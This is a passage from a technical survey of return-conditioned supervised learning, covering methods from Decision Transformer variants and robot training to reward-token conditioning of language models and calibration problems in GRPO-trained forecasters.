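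In a task with several steps, an action's expected return also depends on what the agent does next. Suppose roadworks lengthen the ring road trip to 44 minutes, for a return of 16. The logged trips through the centre average 15, so the ring road looks better on plain averages. But a driver who always turns off at a jam averages 17.5 through the centre, and labels from dynamic programming would lead her through the centre. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 method, QDT, that uses such labels. It learns an optimal Q function, relabels the data with it, and trains a Decision Transformer on the new labels.

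As with ESPER's labels, subtracting each reward from the first target gives the wrong request, so the operator also needs a new rule for choosing it. The program can estimate the best label in each state, or it can use advantages as labels, so that the same request works in every state.

### Asking for the best return on record

Liu and colleagues keep the observed returns as labels and change only the target return. At every step, their program sets the target to the highest return-to-go in the data from the current state.

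In Zhou and colleagues' example, only action 2 earns a point, and each of the two trajectories takes it once, at different steps. The second choice is assumed to take place in the same state either way. With an initial target of 1, ordinary RCSL always earns 1, because its target drops to 0 once it has earned the point. The new rule sets the target at the second choice to 1 regardless, so it always takes action 2 there. At the first choice the two actions are still equally likely, since both trajectories start with the label 1, so the average return rises to 1.5.

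To reach 2, the program must also change the labels. Working backwards from the end, it replaces each return-to-go with

$$\tilde g_h = \max\{\, r_h + f^\star(s_{h+1}),\;\; r_h + \tilde g_{h+1} \,\}$$

where $f^\star$ is the highest label that any trajectory had from the next state before this pass. The trajectory that starts with action 2 now has the label 2, and asking for 2 selects it. Liu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment with H steps, H − 1 such passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only recorded actions.

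This formula has the maximum from the Bellman equation but not the average over next states, so it does not remove luck. With the drivers' log, the program would set a target of 40 at the depot and send the driver through the centre every morning, whereas ordinary RCSL with a target of 20 takes the ring road, which is better. The paper's first theorem states that the new rule never does worse than ordinary RCSL. The theorem does not mention determinism, but its proof treats each action as leading to a single next state. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the method can fail in stochastic environments and leave the problem open.

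In large problems, few states occur twice, so a network has to estimate the highest return. Quantile regression can do this by predicting a value that a chosen share of the returns fall below. In a simulated maze where 10% of the trajectories reached the goal, the agent could join trajectories with a share of 0.95 but not with 0.85. When only 1% reached the goal, it needed a share of 0.99.

### A penalty for requests that lower the value

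Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, also keep the observed returns as labels, but they train a Q function alongside the policy. Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, takes a stretch of recorded data, shifts all its return-to-go tokens by the same random amount δ, and compares the actions that the policy predicts before and after the shift. If the request went up and the action's Q-value went down, or the reverse, training adds a penalty:

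$$\big|\,Q(s, \hat a^{\delta}) - Q(s, \hat a)\,\big|$$

Here $\hat a$ is the action predicted for the original request and $\hat a^{\delta}$ is the action predicted for the shifted request. There is no penalty if the values move in the same direction as the request. A policy that ignored the request would never be penalized either, so training still needs the supervised loss to make the policy respond to it.

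In the gambling environment, the penalty would discourage switching to the long shot when the target rises from 1 to 5, but the supervised loss would still favour the long shot under the label 5. The result would depend on their relative strength. Yang and Zhang did not test such a task. Their main experiments use the D4RL walkers and mazes, which involve little randomness.

The Q function is trained with the Bellman equation, using the action the policy would take next if given a target return a fixed amount above the recorded one. Yang and Zhang prove that with no increase, the Q function stays close to the behaviour policy's values, while a large enough increase leads to the best values attainable with recorded actions. They also prove that as the target grows without limit, the policy approaches the action with the highest Q-value, provided the data cover every action. A third theorem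 shows that far fewer policies respect the ordering than exist in general, which tightens Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound for finite data, though Yang and Zhang offer this only as an intuition for the results.

The scores below are averages over the nine D4RL walking datasets. QT is an earlier method that trains the policy both to imitate the data and to choose actions with high Q-values.

| Method | Q function? | Average score |
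|---|---|---|
| Small RvS network, best of three fixed targets | no | 58.2 |
| Small RvS network, best return on record | no | 66.9 |
| Decision Transformer | no | 74.7 |
| Decision Transformer, best return on record | no | 76.4 |
| The same with a Q function added | yes | 85.0 |
| QT | yes | 89.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | yes | 95.2 |

The first five rows come from Liu and colleagues. Their rule helps the small network most. But Emmons and colleagues got 71.7 from that network by tuning the target for each task, so the rule mainly removes the need for tuning. For the transformer, adding a Q function helps much more than changing the request.

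Yang and Zhang also conditioned each policy on a range of target returns and measured how far the achieved returns were from the targets. The typical gap was 9.0 points for Q-ALIGN DT, 21.4 for Decision Transformer and 34.2 for QT, which favors high values whatever the target. Some of Q-ALIGN DT's improvement comes from an extra layer in its network. Removing that layer increases the gap on the medium datasets from 9.2 to 14.2 but hardly changes the scores.

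### Opponents and random transitions

When the randomness comes from an opponent's choices, the average return is the wrong label if a stronger opponent may appear later. Tang and Marques give an example in which the agent picks one of two actions and the opponent then replies. Either action can earn 6. The first has the higher average against random replies, but it earns 0 against the best reply, while the second always earns at least 1. Conditioning on an observed return of 6 can still select the first action, and ESPER's average-return label is higher for that action. Minimax labels give each action its return against the best reply. These labels are 0 and 1, so conditioning on the highest one selects the second action.

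Two networks, trained in turn, estimate these labels using *expectile regression*, which minimizes a squared error that weights overestimates and underestimates differently. For the opponent's replies, an overestimate counts 99 times as much as an underestimate, which pushes the prediction towards the lowest return. The weights are reversed for the agent's next action. Equal weights would give the ordinary average, so the operator can adjust the weights to choose how cautious the labels are.

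The minimax policy averaged 0.02 in Connect Four against an opponent that played optimally 70% of the time, compared with −0.42 for ESPER and −0.57 for Decision Transformer. All three lost nearly every game against a perfect opponent. Tang and Marques also tested simulated robots while an adversary interfered with their movements. The minimax policy had the best worst-case return on five of nine datasets, but results often varied widely between runs.

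Random transitions break this method because the network that looks for the agent's best next action sees only what followed in the data. If a high return came from a lucky transition, the network treats it as something the agent could have chosen. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* gives an example with three actions. The second and third always earn 8. After the first, the opponent has two replies:

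- One reply leads to a state worth 5 with probability 90% and to a state worth 15 with probability 10%.
- The other always leads to the state worth 15.

The best reply to the first action is therefore the random one, which gives the agent an average return of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. The minimax networks value each reply at the highest return that followed it. This is 15 for both replies, so they value the first action at 15 and rank it above a guaranteed 8.

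The correction, called CART, adds a network trained with ordinary squared error to average over the random transitions. The label combines a maximum over the agent's next action, an average over chance and a minimum over the opponent's replies, and the first action gets its true value of 6. CART had the highest average worst-case return over five small invented games, where the data contained every possible trajectory. Its developers suggest testing it next on simplified forms of poker.

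### Robots with positive and negative labels

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger system that conditions on advantage, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence built and trained with a method called RECAP. The policy is a vision-language-action model with nearly five billion parameters. It receives camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for two robot arms.

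A person marks each attempt at a task as a success or a failure. Every step costs one point and a failure brings a large penalty at the end, so in successful attempts the return-to-go is minus the number of steps left. A second network learns to predict this return from the images and the instruction, and its average prediction serves as the value function V. The advantage of an action is then

$$A_t = r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

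which compares how things stand after N steps with what the value network expected at the start. If the result exceeds a threshold set for the task, the program adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the model's input for that action, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". When the robot is working, its input always includes the positive label. If a human operator takes over to correct a mistake, the program labels the correction positive regardless of the estimate, on the assumption that experts' corrections are good.

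Such labels can still reflect luck, because the value network averages only over what might happen after the N steps, while the label uses the one recorded outcome of the steps themselves. For the driver at the depot, with N = 1 and the logged drivers' values, a centre trip has an advantage of −10 + 50 − 18 = 22 if the bridge is clear and about −11 if it is jammed. A ring-road trip has an advantage of 2. With a threshold of 0, the positive trips are all 300 on the ring road and the 50 through the centre when the bridge was clear, so the policy takes the centre on one morning in seven. With a threshold of 5, only those 50 centre trips are positive, so the policy takes the centre every day. A fitted Q function would average over whether the bridge is clear or jammed and give every centre trip the same advantage of −3. The advantage labels of 2019 reflected even more luck, since they used the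 whole observed return.

Amin and colleagues measure throughput, the number of successes per hour, on tasks that include folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. They do not measure how much chance affects these tasks. RECAP more than doubled throughput on espresso and on varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a version trained only up to the demonstration stage. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

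Box assembly needed two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections. Throughput fell after the first round and had doubled after the second. Without corrections, two rounds of 300 attempts raised throughput on T-shirts and shorts by 50%.

These gains combine the effects of new data and the labels. To separate the two, Amin and colleagues trained policies on the same robot data with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates actions more strongly the higher their advantage. Conditioning on the label gave by far the highest throughput. This is good evidence that conditioning was an effective way to use the value estimates on the T-shirts and shorts task, the only one the comparison covers.

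### The cost of estimating values

The policy in these systems still learns by prediction, but its labels are only as accurate as the value estimates. If a Q network overestimated the long shot's value at 2 points, a policy conditioned on the highest label would take the long shot every time, which is the kind of error supervised training was meant to avoid.

The drawbacks depend on how a program estimates the values. Amin and colleagues train their value network directly on observed returns, so this step is also supervised learning and avoids the Bellman recursion. They concede that this estimate is less optimal than a Q function that can learn from other policies' data, but found it simple and highly reliable. The estimate reflects the average quality of the behaviour in the data, so improving on that depends on collecting new attempts. To avoid drift, they restart both networks from their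 pretrained versions in every round.

Yang and Zhang use the recursion and need more safeguards. They train two Q functions, pretraining both, and use the lower estimate. They penalise only errors in the order of the values, because the sizes may be unreliable. In mazes where reward is rare, they had to train the Q function with IQL, another value-based method. They also warn that raising the request too far while training the Q function can make it unstable.

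Researchers disagree about whether such methods still count as RCSL. On a strict view, RCSL uses the result that actually followed an action and needs no dynamic programming. Liu and colleagues present their main method as an advance on RCSL for this reason, and call the version with a Q function a hybrid. Schmidhuber made a similar concession about his proposal to estimate expected rewards. On a broader view, a method counts as RCSL if its policy learns to predict recorded actions with some measure of quality as an input. Tang and Marques class their minimax method this way, and Amin and colleagues describe theirs as closely related to upside-down reinforcement learning.

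The strict view is more useful for predicting failures because the theorems that require a nearly deterministic environment apply to observed returns. If the labels are exact Q-values, randomness does no harm, so the main concern is how accurately the Q-values are estimated.

An operator with good estimates could also choose the action with the highest value directly, without conditioning. Amin and colleagues did not train their robot policy with standard policy-gradient methods because those methods normally need the probability of each action, which is hard to compute given how the policy generates continuous movements. Weighted imitation avoids this difficulty but largely ignores poor attempts, whereas a conditioned policy can learn from them under the negative label.

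## How language models are trained on reward tokens

Physical Intelligence labels its robot data with short pieces of text, and by 2022 researchers were already using similar markers to train language models. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Adding that token to the text gives the next state. A trajectory is a complete piece of text, and a *reward token* is a marker for its outcome label. The reward usually applies to a whole sentence or answer, so there is no target return to lower after each step.

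Ordinary *pretraining* is behaviour cloning, since the language model learns to predict a huge collection of documents. It reproduces insults, private addresses and careless code because its data contain them. Reward tokens let the model learn from such text while the operator asks for better text.

### Conditional training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, add the markers before pretraining begins. Their program splits each document into segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in code, and a scoring function gives each segment a reward. If the reward reaches a fixed threshold, the program puts a marker meaning "good" in front of the segment. Otherwise it puts a marker meaning "bad" there. If the scoring function counts personal details, for example, a short notice gets these markers:

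| Segment | Details found | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| The choir meets on Thursdays. | 0 | good |
| To join, write to anna@example.org. | 1 | bad |
| Beginners are welcome. | 0 | good |

Training then proceeds as usual, with the markers as part of the text. For segments $x^1, \dots, x^n$ with markers $c^1, \dots, c^n$, the model maximises

$$\mathcal{L} = \log \pi(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

and so learns to predict the markers as well as the words. To generate text, the operator supplies the good marker and the model continues from there. The program sets the probability of the bad marker to zero, because otherwise the model could produce one and go on to write a bad segment. About 1% of segments in the training data stay unmarked, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

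Bayes' rule gives the probability of a segment x after a good marker, just as it gave the driver's choice of road:

$$P(x \mid \text{context, good}) = P(x \mid \text{context})\,\frac{P(\text{good} \mid x, \text{context})}{P(\text{good} \mid \text{context})}$$

The scoring function always gives the same segment in the same context the same marker, so the numerator of the fraction is either 1 or 0. Bad segments get zero probability, and all good segments, including those that barely passed, become more likely by the same factor. In theory, this is the same as cloning only the good segments, but in practice the network also learns from the bad ones.

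Korbak and colleagues tried this on three tasks. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of text, both very small numbers by current standards.

| Aim | Scoring function | A segment is good if |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid offensive text | a classifier's estimate of the probability that a sentence is toxic | the probability is below about 0.06% |
| Avoid personal information | the number of details, such as email addresses, that a detection program finds per character | the program finds none |
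| Follow the Python style guide | the number of violations that a style checker finds per character | the checker finds none |

They then generated 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the same functions. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. The score under conditional training was still falling when training ended.

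### Filtering, weighting and hostile prompts

The obvious alternative is to discard the bad text. Korbak and colleagues tested a filter that averages the rewards in each document, drops documents below a threshold, and repeats the rest until the model has trained on as many tokens as it would have without the filter. Because the filter drops whole documents, it would discard the entire choir notice over one email address.

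Filtering ranked first or second at avoiding unwanted output on every task, and beat conditional training on code style. But on personal information and code style, it reduced general ability more than any other method. Korbak and colleagues measured ability by how closely a model's predictions matched those of GPT-3 or, for code, the related model Codex. This measure favours models trained in the ordinary way, so they also ran standard tests. Conditional training slightly outperformed ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage, and nearly matched it on language-understanding tasks after further training. On a test of writing working programs, conditional training did worse than ordinary pretraining and no better than filtering.

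They also tried a version of reward-weighted regression that multiplies each segment's training loss by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's reward. It reduced unwanted text only slightly and made the model much less capable in general. The settings may explain why unwanted text fell so little. Toxicity rewards ranged from −1 to 0 and β was 1, so even the most toxic sentence possible had a weight of 0.37, compared with 1 for a harmless one. The model therefore kept learning to imitate toxic sentences, with no marker to distinguish them from harmless ones.

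Another language model attacked the trained models by writing prompts meant to provoke bad output, using the most successful earlier prompts as examples. After ten rounds, conditional training still did up to ten times better than ordinary pretraining on toxicity and personal information, though the attacks were still becoming more effective. The worst toxicity prompt listed for the ordinary model had an average score of 0.96, and the worst listed for the conditional model had 0.16. On personal information, a prompt made up of several email addresses led the conditional model to an average score of 0.058, higher than the 0.036 for the worst prompt listed for the ordinary model.

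### Marking text from the start or only at the end

Developers usually correct a model's behaviour after pretraining, in a shorter stage called *fine-tuning*. The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

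Korbak and colleagues also tested whether feedback works as well when it is introduced late. They took ordinary models partway through pretraining and used feedback only for the last half or the last tenth of the text. On personal information, where a lower score is better, conditional training from the start scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when feedback covered the last half and 0.0023 when it covered the last tenth. Conditional training from the start also made the model harder to attack. Its score on personal information took ten rounds of hostile prompts to rise to the level that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

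This comparison has two weaknesses. First, adding new markers to a trained model made it worse for about the first 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter fine-tuning run, so a better way of introducing them might narrow the gap. Second, all the fine-tuning was supervised. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning but left it out because its results were not competitive. The experiment shows that early feedback beats late feedback for supervised methods on small models, but it doesn't test conditional training against a well-tuned RLHF system.

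### Quark

Conditional training uses a fixed collection of text. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, repeat the loop instead, much as upside-down reinforcement learning does. The name stands for "Quantized Reward Konditioning". The algorithm begins with a pretrained model, a set of prompts and a scoring function. It fills a pool with scored continuations of the prompts, and then repeats these steps:

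1. Sort the pool by score and divide it into K groups of equal size, called *quantiles*. Each group has its own reward token.
2. Train the model to reproduce each continuation from its prompt and reward token.
3. Give the model every prompt again, this time with the token for the top group, and add the scored continuations to the pool.

The training objective in the second step is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}^k}\Big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big)\Big]$$

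Here x is the prompt, y the continuation, $r_k$ the token for group k and $\mathcal{D}^k$ the contents of that group. The first term is ordinary supervised learning. The second penalizes drift from the original model $p_0$. It compares the two models' probabilities for the next token at each position and is zero where they agree. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

With five groups, a fifth of a typical prompt's continuations are in the top group, so one exact round of training would make them five times as likely. Larger changes need more rounds. The standard for the top group also rises as the pool improves, so a continuation that was once in the top fifth can fall into a lower group. Brun and Sun's convergence theorem assumes a fixed criterion for success, so it does not cover this procedure.

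Quark ranks continuations of all prompts together. A prompt that tends to lead to insults may therefore have few continuations in the top group, even if some are as mild as the prompt allows. Kumar and colleagues had addressed a similar problem by subtracting the value of the state from the return. Quark has no value function, so it doesn't need the second network that PPO does.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, using Google's public Perspective service to score toxicity. They generated 25 continuations for each test prompt and counted the prompts for which at least one was toxic. They also measured *perplexity*, which is lower when another language model assigns the text a higher probability. Fluent text has low perplexity.

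| Model | At least one toxic continuation, usual prompts | Same, story-writing prompts | Perplexity, usual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 61.0% | 11.3 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 4.8% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 1.8% | 12.5 |

Quark's lead over PPO is small on prompts like those used in training. Human judges found each model's text less toxic in 12% of pairs, but they more often preferred Quark's for fluency and relevance. On story-writing prompts, which neither model had trained on, they judged Quark's text less toxic in 15% of pairs and PPO's in 8%.

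The results were similar for sentiment. When asked to continue negative prompts positively, Quark succeeded 46.6% of the time and PPO 43.1%. Quark also reduced repetition, but not as well as *unlikelihood training*, which directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens. Combining the two worked best, with an overall score of 3.87 from human judges, compared with 3.00 for unlikelihood training alone and 2.77 for Quark alone.

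Lu and colleagues also trained on the top group only, which is a repeated form of percentile cloning. The rate of toxic continuations on their validation prompts fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the text became much less varied. They suspect that the model overfitted to the few texts in that group. Including the lower groups therefore helped to keep the language natural. When the program sampled with random reward tokens instead of the top one, the average toxicity of the worst continuation rose from 0.19 to 0.29.

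### Graded attributes

A single marker combines everything that people like or dislike about an answer. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with grades from 0 to 9 for seven attributes, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity. One model learns to predict these grades from human ratings, then grades a larger collection of conversations. A second model learns to write each response from the prompt and the grades.

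In the last step, the second model writes new responses with the requested quality set to 9. The first model grades them, and the second trains on them, labelled with those grades. This is relabelling again, since a response requested at 9 but graded 6 becomes an example of a 6.

On 80 test questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, the version with 43 billion parameters scored 104.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's total. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF scored 94.2%. But the two had different base models and training data, so the difference can't be credited to the method alone. All these systems are now far out of date.

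*HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that nothing in the original SteerLM training explicitly makes responses match the requested grades. Its SteerLM 2.0 method samples several responses and trains the model towards the distribution that the grading model implies for a given request. Bayes' rule relates this distribution, P(response | prompt, grades), to the grading model's P(grades | prompt, response).

Training can also move a model too far from where it started. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reported this drift, along with very high perplexity, for its version of SteerLM in a comparison of methods on dialogue. That version differed from the original in several ways, so the result may not apply to Dong and colleagues' models.

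### Verbal feedback

*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts two answers to the same question into one training sequence. The question comes first, then the word "Bad" and the answer people liked less, then "Good" and the answer they preferred. As the model learns to predict the good answer, it can therefore compare it with the bad one. Other templates use whole phrases, such as "a good summary" and "a worse summary". When the model is in use, the operator supplies only the positive phrase.

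Training counts errors only in the answers, so the model doesn't learn to write the feedback itself. The two answers are often similar, so the model could predict the second by copying most of the first. To discourage this, training hides up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random.

The experiments used base models such as GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. 75 human judges compared pairs of outputs, and the figures below are the percentages of pairs in which they preferred each method's output. The remaining pairs were ties.

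| Task and rival method | Chain of Hindsight | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, against RLHF | 45.3 | 30.8 |
| Summaries, against a single marker | 42.3 | 29.6 |
| Dialogue, against RLHF | 36.9 | 23.4 |
| Dialogue, against a single marker | 36.8 | 22.1 |

Fine-tuning with a single marker, a simpler method that puts one feedback label in front of each answer, came close to RLHF on an automatic measure of summary quality. Pairing the answers seems to matter more than how the feedback is worded. When the judges compared full phrases with plain "Good" and "Bad", they saw no difference in 74% of pairs and preferred the phrases in 15%. The advantage also depends on model size, since the smallest models did slightly better with ordinary fine-tuning.

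### Sources of the labels and of the idea

In all four methods, the label is a judgement of the text, not a record of what happened after somebody used it, such as whether a customer bought something or a patient recovered.

| Method | The label is computed from | Use of Decision Transformer | Use of upside-down reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | the text alone, by a classifier or checking program | cited as a parallel | cited as a parallel |
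| Quark | the text alone, by a classifier or a count of repeated phrases | named as an inspiration | not named in the main text |
| SteerLM | the prompt and response, by a model trained on human ratings | cited only as other researchers' work | not named among related work |
| Chain of Hindsight | people's preferences between two texts | compared with single-marker fine-tuning | not named in the main text |

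Only Quark takes the idea directly from Decision Transformer. It also credits PPO for the penalty and *control codes* for the tokens. Control codes mark properties such as the source or style of a text. Language researchers developed them separately from reinforcement learning, and Korbak and colleagues trace conditional training to this work, from 2017 onwards. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel instead credit hindsight experience replay, a reinforcement learning method that relabels failed attempts with the goals they happened to reach. They suggest that later versions could use feedback from outside the text, such as whether a program passes its tests.

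### Reward tokens beside RLHF today

Reward tokens remain a minority method in published research. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, calls training with numerical rewards, as in RLHF, the most extensively studied strategy. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence as pretraining, instruction tuning, and then either RLHF, feedback from another AI system, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. These accounts are weaker evidence about what companies do in unpublished training runs.

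Some larger developers have used reward tokens. Korbak and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which Google got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data for its PaLM 2 model. NVIDIA included SteerLM as an alternative to RLHF in the guide to its model-training toolkit.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) calls control tokens early work on safety in pretraining, but its own pretraining method uses an online form of DPO, in which a judge model compares text the model has just generated. Castillo and colleagues describe a 2025 project by Maini and colleagues that combined harmfulness tags with filtering, rewritten documents and examples of refusals. They also describe projects that mark each document with its source, such as its web address, so that the model learns faster and an operator can steer it.

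Castillo and colleagues extend conditional training from two markers to 844. Each marker stands for a feature of the text's content. A program detects these features by analysing another language model's internal signals. The labels indicate which features are present or absent in the next segment, and are again computed from the text alone. Most are descriptive rather than evaluative, so this method is related to reward-conditioning but is not a direct case of it.

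Without a marker, a model has to infer from the context what kind of text it is continuing, so whoever writes the context can change that inference. A few sentences in the style of an online forum may be enough to make the model write like a forum user. A marker in the text should prevent this, but later text can still counteract it. Castillo and colleagues therefore process the markers in a separate network, which the text cannot alter. They report that their larger model was easier to steer than comparable open models steered with prompts or changes to internal signals, and that it withstood hostile inputs that defeated those methods. It was much more robust than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a widely used model of similar size, but only about as easy to steer.

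## When outcome-tagged text rewards luck

Russo uses language generation as an example of a deterministic environment because adding a token to a text always produces the old text with that token at the end. The model may pick its tokens at random, but the same tokens always produce the same text. If the outcome label is also a fixed function of the text, like the verdict of a toxicity classifier or a style checker, the same text always gets the same label, so conditioning on reward tokens does not select for luck.

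Russo's factor M, which grows when the successful trajectories contain too few unlucky states, is then exactly 1. An excess prediction loss of 0.02 can lower the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. But this loss is the total over the whole text, so in a 500-token answer it averages only 0.00004 per token. The guarantee is therefore weak for long answers unless the model fits the data extremely closely.

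The scorer can still be wrong. If a classifier misses a certain insult, it misses it every time, so scoring the text again doesn't help, and the model learns to write that insult after the good marker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies this separate problem in reinforcement learning. In its simulations, some policies became less correct as their rewards from a faulty checker rose.

### How luck enters the labels

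Luck enters when the label depends on something outside the text, or when somebody else writes part of the text.

Ratings are the simplest case, because readers disagree. Suppose that half of all readers give a joke-filled answer 10 out of 10 and the other half give it 2, while every reader gives a plain answer 8. The joke-filled answer averages only 6, but it is the only one ever tagged with a 10, so a model asked for a 10 will write joke-filled answers. A thumbs up or down is safer because, by Russo's theorem, exact imitation of the approved answers cannot lower the approval rate. M is 1 in both cases because it depends only on how the text develops, so it does not measure luck in the label.

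Forecasts are labeled by whether the event later happens, investment tips by whether the price rises, and headlines by whether readers click. The same headline may spread widely on a quiet day and go unnoticed on the day of an election.

In a conversation, the other person's replies are part of the environment. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) describes dialogue this way, and *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds the user's thumbs up or down as the reward. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the real tasks that involve chance. Tool results also involve chance, since the same search may return a useful page one day and nothing the next. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) models language agents as acting in an environment they can only partly observe.

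Suppose an assistant asks customers for details of a fault, and half reply clearly. It solves 90% of the cases with clear replies and 30% of the others, so three quarters of its successes involve a clear reply. A model that imitates those successes will get unclear replies half the time, but only a quarter of its training examples contain one. M is therefore 2, and the same excess loss of 0.02 can now lower the success rate by 14 percentage points.

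A model can also reach a right answer by guessing. *ContextRL* (2026) shows a model that chose the correct option in a physics question after mistaking two repelling magnets for attracting ones. The same answer would be right every time that question was asked, so the question itself isn't random. But developers want the training to carry over to new questions, where the model can reuse its way of reasoning but not its answer. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) points out that a reward based only on the final answer is the same however the model reached it, even if the model guessed and added a justification afterwards.

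Finally, the author may have known something that the text leaves out. If some confident share tips came from people who had seen the company's accounts early, those tips would earn many of the "profitable" markers. A model asked for a profitable tip would copy their confidence without having seen any accounts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that conditioning a language model uses hidden states of the world to produce particular outcomes. Here, the hidden state is the author's knowledge.

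### Bold and cautious forecasts

The next example is an illustration with invented numbers. An event has a probability of 0.6, and no available information allows a better estimate. Half of the forecasts in the training data are cautious and give 0.6, while the other half are bold and give 0.99. Each forecast's score is its squared error, known as the Brier score, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The expected errors are

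$$\text{cautious: } 0.6\times 0.4^2 + 0.4\times 0.6^2 = 0.24 \qquad \text{bold: } 0.6\times 0.01^2 + 0.4\times 0.99^2 \approx 0.39$$

The cautious forecast is better on average. Squared error is a *strictly proper* scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability, as *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) explains. But a reward token records a single score, not the expected score.

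Suppose a "top score" token goes to every forecast with an error below 0.05. A cautious forecast has an error of 0.16 or 0.36, so it never gets the token. A bold one gets it whenever the event happens. A model conditioned on the token therefore always forecasts 0.99, and its average error is 0.39, compared with 0.32 for the mix of forecasts in the data. Other rules for awarding the token give different results.

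| Which forecasts get the token | Cautious ones that get it | Bold ones that get it | Cautious share after conditioning | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error below 0.05 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0.392 |
| Error below 0.2 | 60% | 60% | 50% | 0.316 |
| Error below 0.4 | 100% | 60% | 62.5% | 0.297 |
| Each forecast, with probability 1 minus its error | 76% | 61% | 56% | 0.308 |
| Expected error of 0.24 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.240 |

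A lenient threshold improves the forecasts because it excludes only confident forecasts that turned out wrong. The fourth rule, Russo's faithful label, is again safe but slow. Only the last rule removes luck from the label, and it requires knowing the event's probability.

### Reinforcement learning on the same scores

Reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO raise or lower the probability of each sampled forecast according to how its reward compares with a baseline. When the penalty is squared error, a bold forecast gains a little if the event happens and loses a lot if it doesn't. Over many samples, the losses outweigh the gains, and the model's forecasts become less extreme.

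This difference comes more from the reward than from the algorithm. Russo proves that the first gradient step in imitating successes points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, with success as the reward. Reinforcement learning would also make the model bold if the top-score token were the only reward. It avoids this when the reward reflects the size of each error.

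One popular algorithm partly discards that size. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the forecasting example, a group with equal numbers of cautious and bold forecasts gives a bold forecast these advantages:

| Calculation | Event happens (60%) | Event doesn't happen (40%) | Average |
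|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | +0.08 | −0.31 | −0.076 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |

The division gives the rare large loss no more weight than the frequent small gain, so the average changes sign and training now favours the bold forecast.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) observed this effect and traced it to the division. In a simulation with 20 kinds of question, each with its own true probability, GRPO learned to give the lowest available forecast whenever the probability was below one half and the highest whenever it was above. They then trained a four-billion-parameter language model to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies was 29 percentage points with GRPO, but about 4 points with either PPO or GRPO without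 the division. All three versions predicted the more likely outcome about equally well, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on questions from Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts on future events. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, only 7.9% were that extreme, although some answers contained gibberish or switched between languages. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also trains on real events and subtracts only the group mean.

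### Tests on forecasts and investments

No published experiment appears to have added tags that depend on chance to text, conditioned a language model on the best tag, and measured whether the model gambled. The closest evidence comes from related kinds of training.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* describes a form of success filtering. The program generated 73,632 forecasts with written reasoning and kept those with a lower squared error than the average human forecast. According to the paper, this can cause overconfidence. If the crowd forecasts 0.6 and the true probability is 0.6, a forecast of 0.99 beats the crowd 60% of the time, despite having a higher expected error. The program therefore discarded forecasts more than 0.15 from the crowd's, and averaged the rest with the crowd's forecast before training on them. With a crowd forecast of 0.6, the highest training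 target was 0.675. The finished system, which combined several models, was well calibrated, but this doesn't show what the filter would have done without these safeguards.

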